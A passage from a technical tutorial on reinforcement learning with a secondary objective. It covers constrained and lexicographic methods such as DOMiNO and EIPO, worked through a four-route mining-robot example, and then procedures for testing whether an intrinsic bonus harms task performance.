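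## Pursuing the second objective only while the task is done well enough

A designer who chooses a weight β has to guess how the agent will respond to it. It may be easier to say how much task return the agent can give up. A near-optimality constraint uses this number directly. Let V_task(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, V_interest(π) its expected discounted interest, and V* the best achievable task return. The agent should then

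maximise V_interest(π) subject to V_task(π) ≥ αV*,

where α is a fraction that the designer chooses. Researchers call a problem with one reward to maximise and limits on others a constrained Markov decision process.

In the four-route example, V* is 8.1. If the agent must take the same route on every trip, α determines the route as follows.

| α | Lowest acceptable task return | Acceptable routes | Route with the most interest |
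|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.695 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.29 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6.48 | all four | 4 |

The constraint can select route 3, which no value of β can. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the interest signal, because multiplying every interest value by ten leaves the table unchanged.

### A floor for the average or for every trip

Most methods apply the constraint to the average return, so a good trip can make up for a bad one. At α = 0.9, the agent therefore does better by choosing randomly between routes 2 and 4 than by taking route 3. With the right probabilities, this mixture matches route 3's task return of 7.29 and collects more interest. Solutions to such problems typically include random choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the best policy under L constraints randomises in up to L states. Here there is one constraint, and the agent randomises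 only at the start.

If every trip has to return at least 7.29, the agent can never take route 4, and route 3 is best. This version is harder to guarantee when the same route gives different results on different days. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to satisfy constraints with probability one by adding information to the state.

Forbidding random choices would also lead to route 3. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) acknowledges that a policy that chooses actions at random is hard to explain or hold anyone accountable for. But he shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

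An average constraint also combines results from different starting states, so the right behaviour in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another. In Szepesvári's example, an agent that starts on the left can stay there for no reward, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. The average constrained reward must not be negative. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, an agent that starts there should stay with probability 2/3. If all episodes start on the left, it should always stay.

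### A weight that adjusts itself

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to combine the objective and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = V_interest(π) + μ(V_task(π) − αV*).

The multiplier μ cannot be negative. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks μ to make L as small as possible. If the policy meets the constraint, the bracket is zero or positive, so the opponent can do no better than μ = 0, which leaves V_interest(π). If the policy misses the constraint, the bracket is negative, and the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising μ. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

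For any fixed μ, the term μαV* is the same for every policy, so the agent only has to maximise V_interest(π) + μV_task(π). This is the return from a reward of interest + μR. Dividing this reward by μ gives R + (1/μ) × interest, so the learner again trains on a weighted sum, with β = 1/μ.

Unlike a fixed weight, μ changes during training. After each policy update, the algorithm sets

μ ← max(0, μ − η(V_task(π) − αV*)),

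where η is a step size. The task reward gains weight when the agent falls below the floor and loses weight when the agent is above it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same alternation between policy and multiplier as a common technique.

The next table shows how the multiplier changes in the four-route example with α = 0.9 and η = 0.1, assuming that the agent finds the best route for each weight.

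| μ | β = 1/μ | Best route | Task return minus 7.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 2.00 | 2 | +0.81 |
| 0.419 | 2.39 | 2 | +0.81 |
| 0.338 | 2.96 | 4 | −0.729 |
| 0.411 | 2.43 | 2 | +0.81 |
| 0.330 | 3.03 | 4 | −0.729 |
| 0.403 | 2.48 | 4 | −0.729 |
| 0.476 | 2.10 | 2 | +0.81 |

The weight μ keeps crossing the threshold of 2.44. In the long run, the agent takes route 4 in about 53% of rounds and its average return is 7.29, as required. But a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets either route 2 or route 4, and route 4's return is below the floor. Szepesvári explains that fixing μ at the threshold doesn't solve this, because the two routes then tie and nothing makes the learner mix them in the right proportion.

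In another example, from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the region between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that an agent learns to do this.

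To fix this, they give the policy μ as an extra input, train it on many values of μ, and keep updating μ after deployment. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the constraints with probability one, and that the loss on the main objective is at most proportional to η. In the mine, a program would track recent task returns and send the robot along route 4 whenever those returns were high enough to allow the detour.

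*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a separate multiplier for each state, instead of a single one, to limit how far a robot's policy departs from a human operator's corrections.

### Is the task reward unchanged?

A learner that uses a multiplier receives a weighted sum of R and the second objective, with weights that change during training, rather than R alone. The method doesn't preserve optimality either, since with α below 1 the designer accepts policies that do worse on the task. R is unchanged only in the loose sense that it remains the measure of success, though the designer now also sets a minimum score on it.

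Setting α to 1 gives a stronger result, because every solution is then optimal for R. In the example, the solution is route 2, and the designer doesn't need to know that β must stay below 2.44. But no policy can beat V*, so the bracket in the update is never positive. Every imperfect policy during training raises μ and nothing lowers it, so interest may end up with almost no weight. An α of 0.99 leaves some room for μ to fall.

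### DOMiNO: different policies that all do the task

In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) use diversity as the second objective. They learn a set of policies that differ as much as possible while each reaches at least α times the best task return (a near-optimality constraint). DOMiNO trains one policy conditioned on a skill label and picks the label at random for each episode.

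To measure diversity, DOMiNO averages the features each policy encounters, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. It then rewards a policy for moving its average away from its nearest neighbour's. If φ(s) is the feature vector in state s, ψ is the policy's average and ψ′ is the neighbour's average, the diversity reward is φ(s) · (ψ − ψ′). Suppose the two features record whether a robot stands on its left or right leg, one policy's average is (0.8, 0.2) and its neighbour's is (0.6, 0.4). The difference is (0.2, −0.2), so the first policy earns 0.2 for each time step on the left leg and −0.2 for each time step on the right.

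This reward would keep pushing the policies apart. A second version multiplies it by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the distance the designer wants. The reward falls to zero at that distance and pulls the policies together beyond it.

Zahavy and colleagues tested DOMiNO mainly on simulated walking robots. With α = 0.9, a set of ten standing policies included ones that stood on both legs, stood on either leg with the other raised forwards or backwards, or stamped. The returns followed α closely for sets of different sizes, and a lower α gave more diverse sets. With fixed weights instead, the results jumped from diverse policies that did the task badly to good policies with little diversity, much as the four-route agent jumps from route 4 to route 2.

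They also compared DOMiNO with SMERL, an earlier method that adds a diversity bonus of fixed size whenever a policy is good enough. SMERL matched DOMiNO's balance of task reward and diversity only with careful tuning. The bonus weight that worked best for a set of ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

A varied set of policies is useful when conditions change. Zahavy and colleagues altered the simulated robot or its surroundings, for example by repeatedly disabling two joints. They tried each of the ten policies for 10 episodes, then tested the best one for another 40. The chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task after small changes, and often scored 1.5 to 2 times as much after larger ones. The single policy had no such trial period, but the experiment also included ten policies trained only on the task, which helps separate the benefit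 of diversity from that of choosing among ten.

DOMiNO could supply the skills for EMMA, whose own training has no minimum task return. At α = 0.9, routes 1, 2 and 3 would remain. Choosing among them with EMMA's softmax would raise the mean task return from 7.28 to 7.77, but mean interest would fall from 0.53 to 0.28 because route 4 would be excluded.

*Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) extended DOMiNO to several constraints and tested it on a real four-legged robot. The constraints required at least 90% of the best return for reaching a target, 80% for smooth and safe movement, and 70% for style. The robot learned to get past a box by jumping onto it or by walking round either side. The constraints were not independent. In simulation, requiring just 50% of the best return for reaching the target and 70%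 for smooth movement was enough to keep the style score above its own minimum.

### EIPO: turning the bonus down when it doesn't help

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applies a constraint to exploration bonuses. Its method, EIPO, trains a mixed policy on the task reward R plus a bonus, and a task-only policy on R alone. The mixed policy must earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy, which corresponds to α = 1.

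The mixed policy trains on (1 + μ)R + bonus. EIPO updates the multiplier by

μ ← μ − η(V_task(mixed) − V_task(task-only)).

If the bonus makes the mixed policy worse at the task, μ rises and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy does better, μ falls. The mixed policy can do better because EIPO compares it with another policy that is still learning, not with the true optimum.

Suppose the bonus in the four-route example is three times the interest signal, μ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the task-only policy already takes a short route. The mixed policy first takes route 4 and earns 1.539 less than the task-only policy, so μ rises to 0.154 and then to 0.308. This lowers the bonus's effective weight to 3/1.308 ≈ 2.29, and the mixed policy switches to route 2. It now earns as much as the task-only policy, so μ stops changing.

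The two policies take turns collecting data, and each learns from the other's experience. This reduces the data needed but works only while the policies behave similarly, so EIPO limits how much an update can exploit differences between them.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games and estimated the probability that one method outscores another. RND with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of outscoring PPO without a bonus, so adding the bonus was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring PPO without a bonus (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), and a 0.59 probability of outscoring a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule.

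A fixed weight does badly overall because the bonus helps in some games and hurts in others. RND helps a great deal on Montezuma's Revenge but hurts on James Bond, and EIPO matched the better method on each. In most games μ rose during training, so the bonus faded, but in Carnival μ fell towards the end and the score jumped. On a selection of games, EIPO also outperformed RND with weights tuned for each game, which suggests that changing the weight during training helps beyond choosing a good fixed weight.

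On the games where RND helps, EIPO's average score was 436 times the PPO level, compared with 427 for RND with normalised task rewards. The confidence intervals are wide, so this shows only that EIPO kept most of the benefit of the bonus. When Chen and colleagues used a different bonus, based on prediction error, with the same starting multiplier and step size, EIPO's gains were less consistent. EIPO therefore replaces the choice of β with other settings that may also need tuning.

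EIPO suits a designer who wants help with exploration. It could lead the mining robot to route 2, but its constraint rules out routes 3 and 4, no matter how valuable the readings are there.

### Using the second objective to break ties

A lexicographic method also puts the task first, but it doesn't need a value for α. In the version by Skalse and colleagues that learns Q-values, the agent keeps every action whose estimated task return is within a tolerance τ of the best, then picks the one among them with the most expected interest. The tolerance allows for noise in the estimates. If the estimates are 8.11 for route 1 and 8.09 for route 2, an agent with a tolerance of 0.05 treats them as tied and takes route 2, which has more expected interest.

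Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions. Taken literally, this condition excludes exact ties, the cases where the second objective matters, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference. For a larger τ, they prove that the agent eventually loses at most τ/(1 − γ) in task return. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, this bound is 0.5, ten times the tolerance, because the agent can give up a little return at every step.

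In one set of tests, lexicographic agents put safety first and an ordinary reward second. In a grid world with dangerous squares, one agent was the safest of all those tested but earned no reward. In a driving task, no agent learned to avoid collisions better than a random driver, but the agents still got better at reaching their destination. Both patterns can be expected when a task comes first instead of safety. The agent may make no progress on the second objective, or it may pursue that objective instead of the task if it can't get better at the task.

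A thresholded ordering lets the agent stop improving at the task once it does it well enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by capping the first objective at a threshold before comparing policies. With a threshold of 7, routes 1, 2 and 3 all count as 7, so route 3 wins on interest. With an unreachable threshold of 9, routes 1 and 2 tie at 8.1 and route 2 wins on interest, whereas no route would satisfy a constraint of at least 9.

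Learning such a policy is harder than defining it. Tercan and Prabhu found that thresholded Q-learning often fails when the main objective is to reach a goal and the others depend on the path taken, as with the mining robot. For example, suppose the robot is next to the goal, where entering is worth 10, and a two-step loop passes something interesting. Looping once and then entering is worth 8.1, still above the threshold of 7, so the robot takes the loop. The estimate of 8.1 is correct only if the robot then enters the goal, but it faces the same choice each time it returns, so it keeps looping and never reaches the goal.

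Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead. Their algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and removes the part of each update that would harm more important objectives.

Lexicographic and constrained problems also have different theoretical properties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent someone's preferences and a lexicographic pair is necessary. It shows that optimal policies for such pairs keep many useful properties of ordinary optimal policies that optimal policies under constraints lose.

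### Curiosity with priorities

Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, compared a weighted sum with a softer kind of priority. Their agents moved around grid worlds, where they had to maintain their energy and physical health and also received a curiosity reward for visiting rarely seen places. The prioritising agent, C-MORE, maximises

−Σ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ)),

where Vₖ is the expected return on objective k and cₖ is its priority. Suppose energy has a priority of 5, curiosity has a priority of 0, and both returns are 2. Raising the energy return by 1 improves the total by 12.7, while raising the curiosity return by 1 improves it by only 0.09. Once the energy return reaches 7, further gains on either objective are worth the same. The agent therefore attends to its energy first without ignoring curiosity completely.

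Al-Husaini and Rolf ran each agent ten times for 100,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of steps on which the accumulated reward for an objective was significantly negative.

| Grid and objective | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|
| Small, energy and health combined | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small, energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small, health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large, energy and health combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
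| Large, energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large, health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

C-MORE achieved this while still exploring effectively. It found the rewarding places faster than the weighted sum on the small grid and about as well on the large one. However, the weighted sum may have been a weak baseline. The curiosity reward could approach 7.9 per step, while a move used only 0.1 energy, and Al-Husaini and Rolf do not report trying smaller weights. The experiment shows that an agent using a badly scaled weighted sum can neglect essential needs, but not that it would do so with a well-tuned one.

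### Estimating the best task return

A near-optimality constraint depends on V*, which nobody knows before training. If the agent has found only route 3 so far, its estimate of V* is 7.29, and α = 0.9 sets the floor at 6.561. Route 4 then appears to satisfy the constraint, although it loses 19% of V* and the designer allowed only 10%. If the agent has never reached the goal, the estimate is 0, so even endless circling meets the floor.

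An estimate that is too high causes the opposite problem. If a noisy critic estimates V* as 9.5, the floor is 8.55 and no route reaches it. The multiplier then keeps rising until the agent ignores interest. DOMiNO keeps the weights on the task and diversity rewards between 0 and 1, so a large multiplier cannot destabilise training, but the second objective still loses its influence.

Researchers have tried several ways to get a better estimate:

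- DOMiNO trains the first policy in its set on the task reward alone and uses its current return. This takes no separate training run, but the floor is too low until that policy has learned the task.
- Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, train the task policy first, fix its return as V*, and then add diverse policies one at a time. Cheng and colleagues also train an expert on the task first, and then start all the skills near the expert's level.
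- Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, let the designer set a target return. One part of their method adds a diversity reward only when the agent is above this target. This avoids estimating V*, but the designer has to know what a good return is.

Training a task-only policy first is the safest choice when the designer has the resources, and the policy's score also serves as the baseline for measuring interference. That score can still become outdated. If a rockfall closes every route except route 4, the best return drops to 6.561, and a robot with a fixed floor of 7.29 can no longer meet its constraint.

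Using a fraction α also works only if returns are positive. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the best possible return is −10, then α = 0.9 requires a return of at least 0.9 × −10 = −9, which no policy can reach. The designer can avoid this by setting the allowed loss as an amount instead of a fraction, for example by requiring V_task(π) ≥ V* − 1.

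## Testing whether the second objective harms the task

Comparing an agent with one trained on R alone shows whether the second objective lowered the task return, but not why. The cause matters because a smaller weight on the second objective fixes some drops in return, while others need longer training or a separate network.

### Three effects to tell apart

A second objective can change the best policy to one that scores worse on the task. In the Agent57 paper, Badia and colleagues put an agent and a coin at random positions in an empty 15 × 15 room. Stepping on the coin gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. With a novelty bonus, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit all the other squares, because taking the coin stops the bonuses. An agent that learns this policy perfectly scores 0 on the task.

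The same network also contained a policy with a bonus weight of 0, for which the shortest path to the coin was still best. This policy performed worse as Badia and colleagues raised the weights of the other policies, because one network had to represent values of very different sizes. So the second objective disturbed this policy's learning without changing which path was best for it. Agent57 was much more robust because it used separate networks. Kapturowski and colleagues later suggested that even separate outputs may be unnecessary once other changes have made training more stable.

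A second objective can also disturb learning by changing during training. A novelty bonus, for example, changes as the agent explores, but the agent cannot see the visit counts that cause the change. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) adds the counts, or a summary of them, to the agent's input. This makes the bonus predictable but gives the agent more states to learn about. If it removes a loss of task return, the changing bonus probably caused that loss.

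The bonus can also skew the data the agent collects. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) describes this for a skill-learning bonus like DIAYN's, which rewards the agent when a classifier can recognise its skill from the state it is in. The classifier cannot do this in a state it has never seen, so the agent loses its bonus as soon as it enters one, before it can find out whether going further would earn a task reward.

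Ordinary training diagnostics may not show that the second objective is harming the task. In experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues, agents stopped exploring because they were avoiding a small penalty. Their critics' errors still fell close to 0, since the return of an agent that never leaves safe squares is easy to predict.

Finally, the agent's behaviour can change while its task return stays the same, as when the mining robot switches from route 1 to route 2. This is not strictly interference, and the robot's designer wants the switch. Such changes are still worth detecting, because R may leave out something that matters, such as how close the robot passes to people.

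| Effect | Task return | Other symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy changes | Lower, and stays lower with more training | The agent usually beats the task-only agent on the combined reward |
| Learning is disturbed | Lower or slower to rise, often in only some runs | The task-only agent may win on the combined reward too |
| Only behaviour changes | The same | The agent visits different places |

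The combined reward in the table is R plus the bonus. Suppose an agent trained with a bonus takes route 4, and the task-only agent takes route 2. At β = 3, the combined return is 9.261 for route 4 and 8.91 for route 2, so route 4 is better under the training reward. At β = 2, the combined returns are 8.361 and 8.64, so the agent on route 4 has failed to find route 2, which has both a higher task return and a higher combined return.

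A win for the agent with the bonus is less conclusive. If the task-only agent had taken route 1, its combined return at β = 2 would be only 8.1, and it would lose even though route 2 still beats the detour. The designer also has to score both agents with the same frozen copy of the bonus, because a novelty bonus otherwise depends on each agent's history.

### A test procedure

1. Train a baseline on R alone, on a task it can learn. If the baseline never reaches the goal, the test can show that the second objective helps but not that it harms.
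2. Match the seeds and the computation. Both agents should get the same number of environment steps and the same number of tuning attempts. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random seeds for the agent and the environment. With a single seed, creating RND's extra networks would use up random numbers, and the two agents would then start in different places. Matched seeds let the designer subtract one return from the other run by run, which removes some of the noise.
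3. Plot the task return alone against environment steps, since the combined reward can rise while the task return falls. Use the policy that the designer will deploy, which is the task policy if there is a separate explorer.
4. Count the failed runs and keep them in the averages. Define failure before looking at the results.
5. Switch the second objective off at the end, continue training and test again, giving the baseline the same extra training. If the task return recovers, the second objective was holding the agent back. With EMMA, switching it off means choosing skills at random, which separates the effect of steering from the effect of the skills.
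6. Vary the strength of the second objective.
7. Compare where the agents go. Compare baseline runs with one another first, to see how much behaviour varies without any second objective.

Testing immediately after switching off a bonus is not enough because, as *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes, old bonuses persist in the agent's value estimates. Suppose the agent has learned route 4 at β = 3, and its critic moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. After the bonus stops, the estimate for route 4 takes six more trips to fall from 9.261 to below 8.1.

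Testing the second objective at several strengths helps because results from a single setting can be misleading. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) halved, doubled and removed the bonus of a language-model agent on a simulated chemistry task. Without the bonus, the agent's performance levelled off lower. Halving or doubling the bonus mainly affected the course of learning, and final performance was similar, so the exact weight didn't matter much on that task.

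In the four-route example, by contrast, the whole loss appears between β = 2.4 and β = 2.5. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends trying more values wherever performance changes sharply. A designer who picks the best weight from these tests should rerun that weight with new seeds, because the highest of several noisy averages is partly due to luck.

### How dropping failed runs hides harm

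Suppose all 10 baseline runs succeed with a return of 0.95. With the second objective, 7 of 10 runs reach 0.95 and the other 3 score 0.

| Measure | Baseline | With the second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of successful runs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Median of all runs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Interquartile mean of all runs | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Mean of all runs | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Failed runs | 0 | 3 |

The mean of successful runs shows none of the harm, and the interquartile mean, which here drops the two highest and two lowest runs, shows only part of it.

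Bhagat and colleagues also used this average for their task curves. They attribute some dips in the curves, including one of EMMA's, to the middle group sometimes including a poor run. Such a dip means at least three of the ten runs were doing badly at that point.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* found that DQN occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment it tested, so these failures are part of how the algorithm performs. A crashed computer, by contrast, can be a good reason to exclude a run. In one environment, about 5% of runs did very badly. At that rate, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

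Small differences in the number of failures are also weak evidence. If the three failures in the table had nothing to do with the second objective, all three would still fall among the runs with that objective about 11% of the time. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, five runs are almost always too few to support strong claims, and even 30 can be too few. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for comparing two algorithms. Reliably identifying the best of several algorithms is harder and can take hundreds or thousands of runs per environment, according to *Position* (2024). Far fewer runs are usually enough to test whether one bonus causes a large loss on one task.

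### A study of five grid worlds

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, carried out several of these steps on five maps from MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds. The agent receives a reward only when it succeeds, and the reward is larger if it finishes sooner. On each map, they trained a PPO baseline and six variants ten times each. The variants used three intrinsic rewards, with and without GRM, which takes each bonus back later in the episode:

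- State count is the visit-count signal, 1/√N.
- Max entropy pays the agent for choosing its actions less predictably.
- ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) pays for prediction error, measured on features that the agent's actions can affect.

On DoorKey-8x8, agents with a bonus reached the maximum return of about 0.95 sooner than the baseline, and state count was fastest. Two baseline runs failed, which lowered the baseline's average to about 0.78. Max entropy also learned the task in only eight runs. GRM delayed learning, as one might expect from a method that later subtracts the bonuses it gives.

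On FourRooms, every variant except max entropy with GRM had a lower average return than the baseline, although state count and ICM with GRM, two of the five, were only slightly worse. The bonuses also did not make the agents cover more of the map. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the bonuses distracted the agents from finding the goal. This is plausible, but they did not continue training without the bonuses, so it is unclear whether the bonuses changed the best policy or only disturbed learning.

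DoorKey-16x16 was too hard for the baseline, which never learned it, so results on this map cannot show harm to the task. They do give some evidence that state count helps. Agents using state count learned the task in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it, a difference that could easily be chance, while the other variants always failed.

On RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open two doors in the right order, state count succeeded in all ten runs without GRM but only seven with it. The two versions used different weights, so GRM may not be the only cause of the drop.

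Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the bonus weight by hand for each map and method, but used one fixed set of PPO settings. This gave the bonuses an advantage over the baseline, so the losses on FourRooms are more convincing than the gains elsewhere.

### Reading the divergence figures

The study also measured how far each variant's movements differed from the baseline's. If S and S′ are the numbers of steps that two agents spend on a square, and N is the total number of steps, the policy divergence is

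(1/N) Σ |S − S′|,

where the sum runs over all squares. It is 0 if the agents divide their time identically and 2 if they never use the same square. A divergence of 0.40 means that one agent would have to spend 20% of its time elsewhere to match the other. In the table, the bonus weight β is in brackets.

| Variant | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty-16x16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 (1) | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.62 (1) | 0.50 (1) |
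| Max entropy | 0.43 (0.001) | 0.77 (0.00005) | 0.84 (0.00001) | 0.99 (0.000001) |
| ICM | 0.31 (0.1) | 0.27 (0.01) | 0.76 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.000001) |
| State count with GRM | 0.37 (1) | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.61 (0.1) |
| Max entropy with GRM | 0.48 (0.001) | 0.78 (0.00005) | 0.67 (0.00001) | 0.55 (0.000001) |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 (0.1) | 0.32 (0.01) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.63 (0.000001) |

These figures are hard to interpret because the study does not report the divergence between two baseline runs. In the four-route example, one task-only agent might learn route 1 and another route 2. If the routes share only the start and the goal, the agents differ on two of the four places they visit, so their divergence is 1.0 even though neither has a second objective.

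Ordinary variation between runs may be large here too, judging by the weights. The highest figure, 0.99, is for a bonus with a weight of one millionth. With six possible actions, entropy cannot exceed ln 6 ≈ 1.79, so this bonus adds at most 0.0000018 per step unless the program rescales it. A bonus that small could hardly change the best policy, but it might still influence an agent that has not yet found any task reward, especially since many versions of PPO rescale their learning signals.

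GRM lowered the divergence from the baseline's behaviour in five of the twelve comparisons and raised it in seven. This does not contradict GRM's guarantee, which does not cover partly trained agents. The length of training is also unclear. The paper gives 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places, and multiplying its settings together gives about 2 million.

A large divergence is not necessarily bad either. On RedBlueDoors, the baseline failed in two runs and did not find an efficient route, so a better agent would have to behave differently.

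### Bonuses on tasks that do not need them

A bonus helps less when the task reward already guides the agent well. Malomgré and Simoens tested RND, ICM and an autoencoder-based novelty bonus on simulated robots that receive a task reward at almost every step. They report that these bonuses can hinder learning, though they show only learning curves, not final scores. The bonuses were about 1% of the task reward. Bonuses that small are unlikely to make a much worse policy the best one, so they more likely disrupted the learning process.

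Frequent task rewards may not be the only cause, however. When Malomgré and Simoens gave rewards only at distant checkpoints, RND and ICM still did worse than no bonus on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, for example, average returns were 53 with RND, 57 with ICM and 89 without a bonus. Poor tuning could explain much of this difference, and so could chance, because each method had five runs and the results varied widely between them.

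Their own bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching states like an expert's, did better. With frequent task rewards, it raised the average return on four of five robots, for example from 3,604 to 5,282 on Ant, but lowered it from 11,217 to 9,867 on HalfCheetah. Some of these agents also practised from the expert's states beforehand, so the bonus may not explain all of the improvement.

How often the agent receives a bonus also matters. E3B, which gives a bonus at every step, distracted Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents when the task reward already guided them along the invisible path. In the same test, NovelD, which rewards only first visits within an episode, had little effect on three of the five agents with memory, slightly harmed one, and raised the other's success rate from 0.67 to 0.82.

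The size of the task can also change the result. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) compared ICM with plain PPO on MultiRoom, a series of grid worlds with increasing numbers of rooms. On the smallest map, PPO could find the goal without a bonus, and ICM performed slightly worse. ICM clearly helped with three and four rooms but had almost no advantage with six. A designer who tests on a smaller map so that the baseline can learn should therefore try several sizes, because the bonus's effect at any one size could be misleading.
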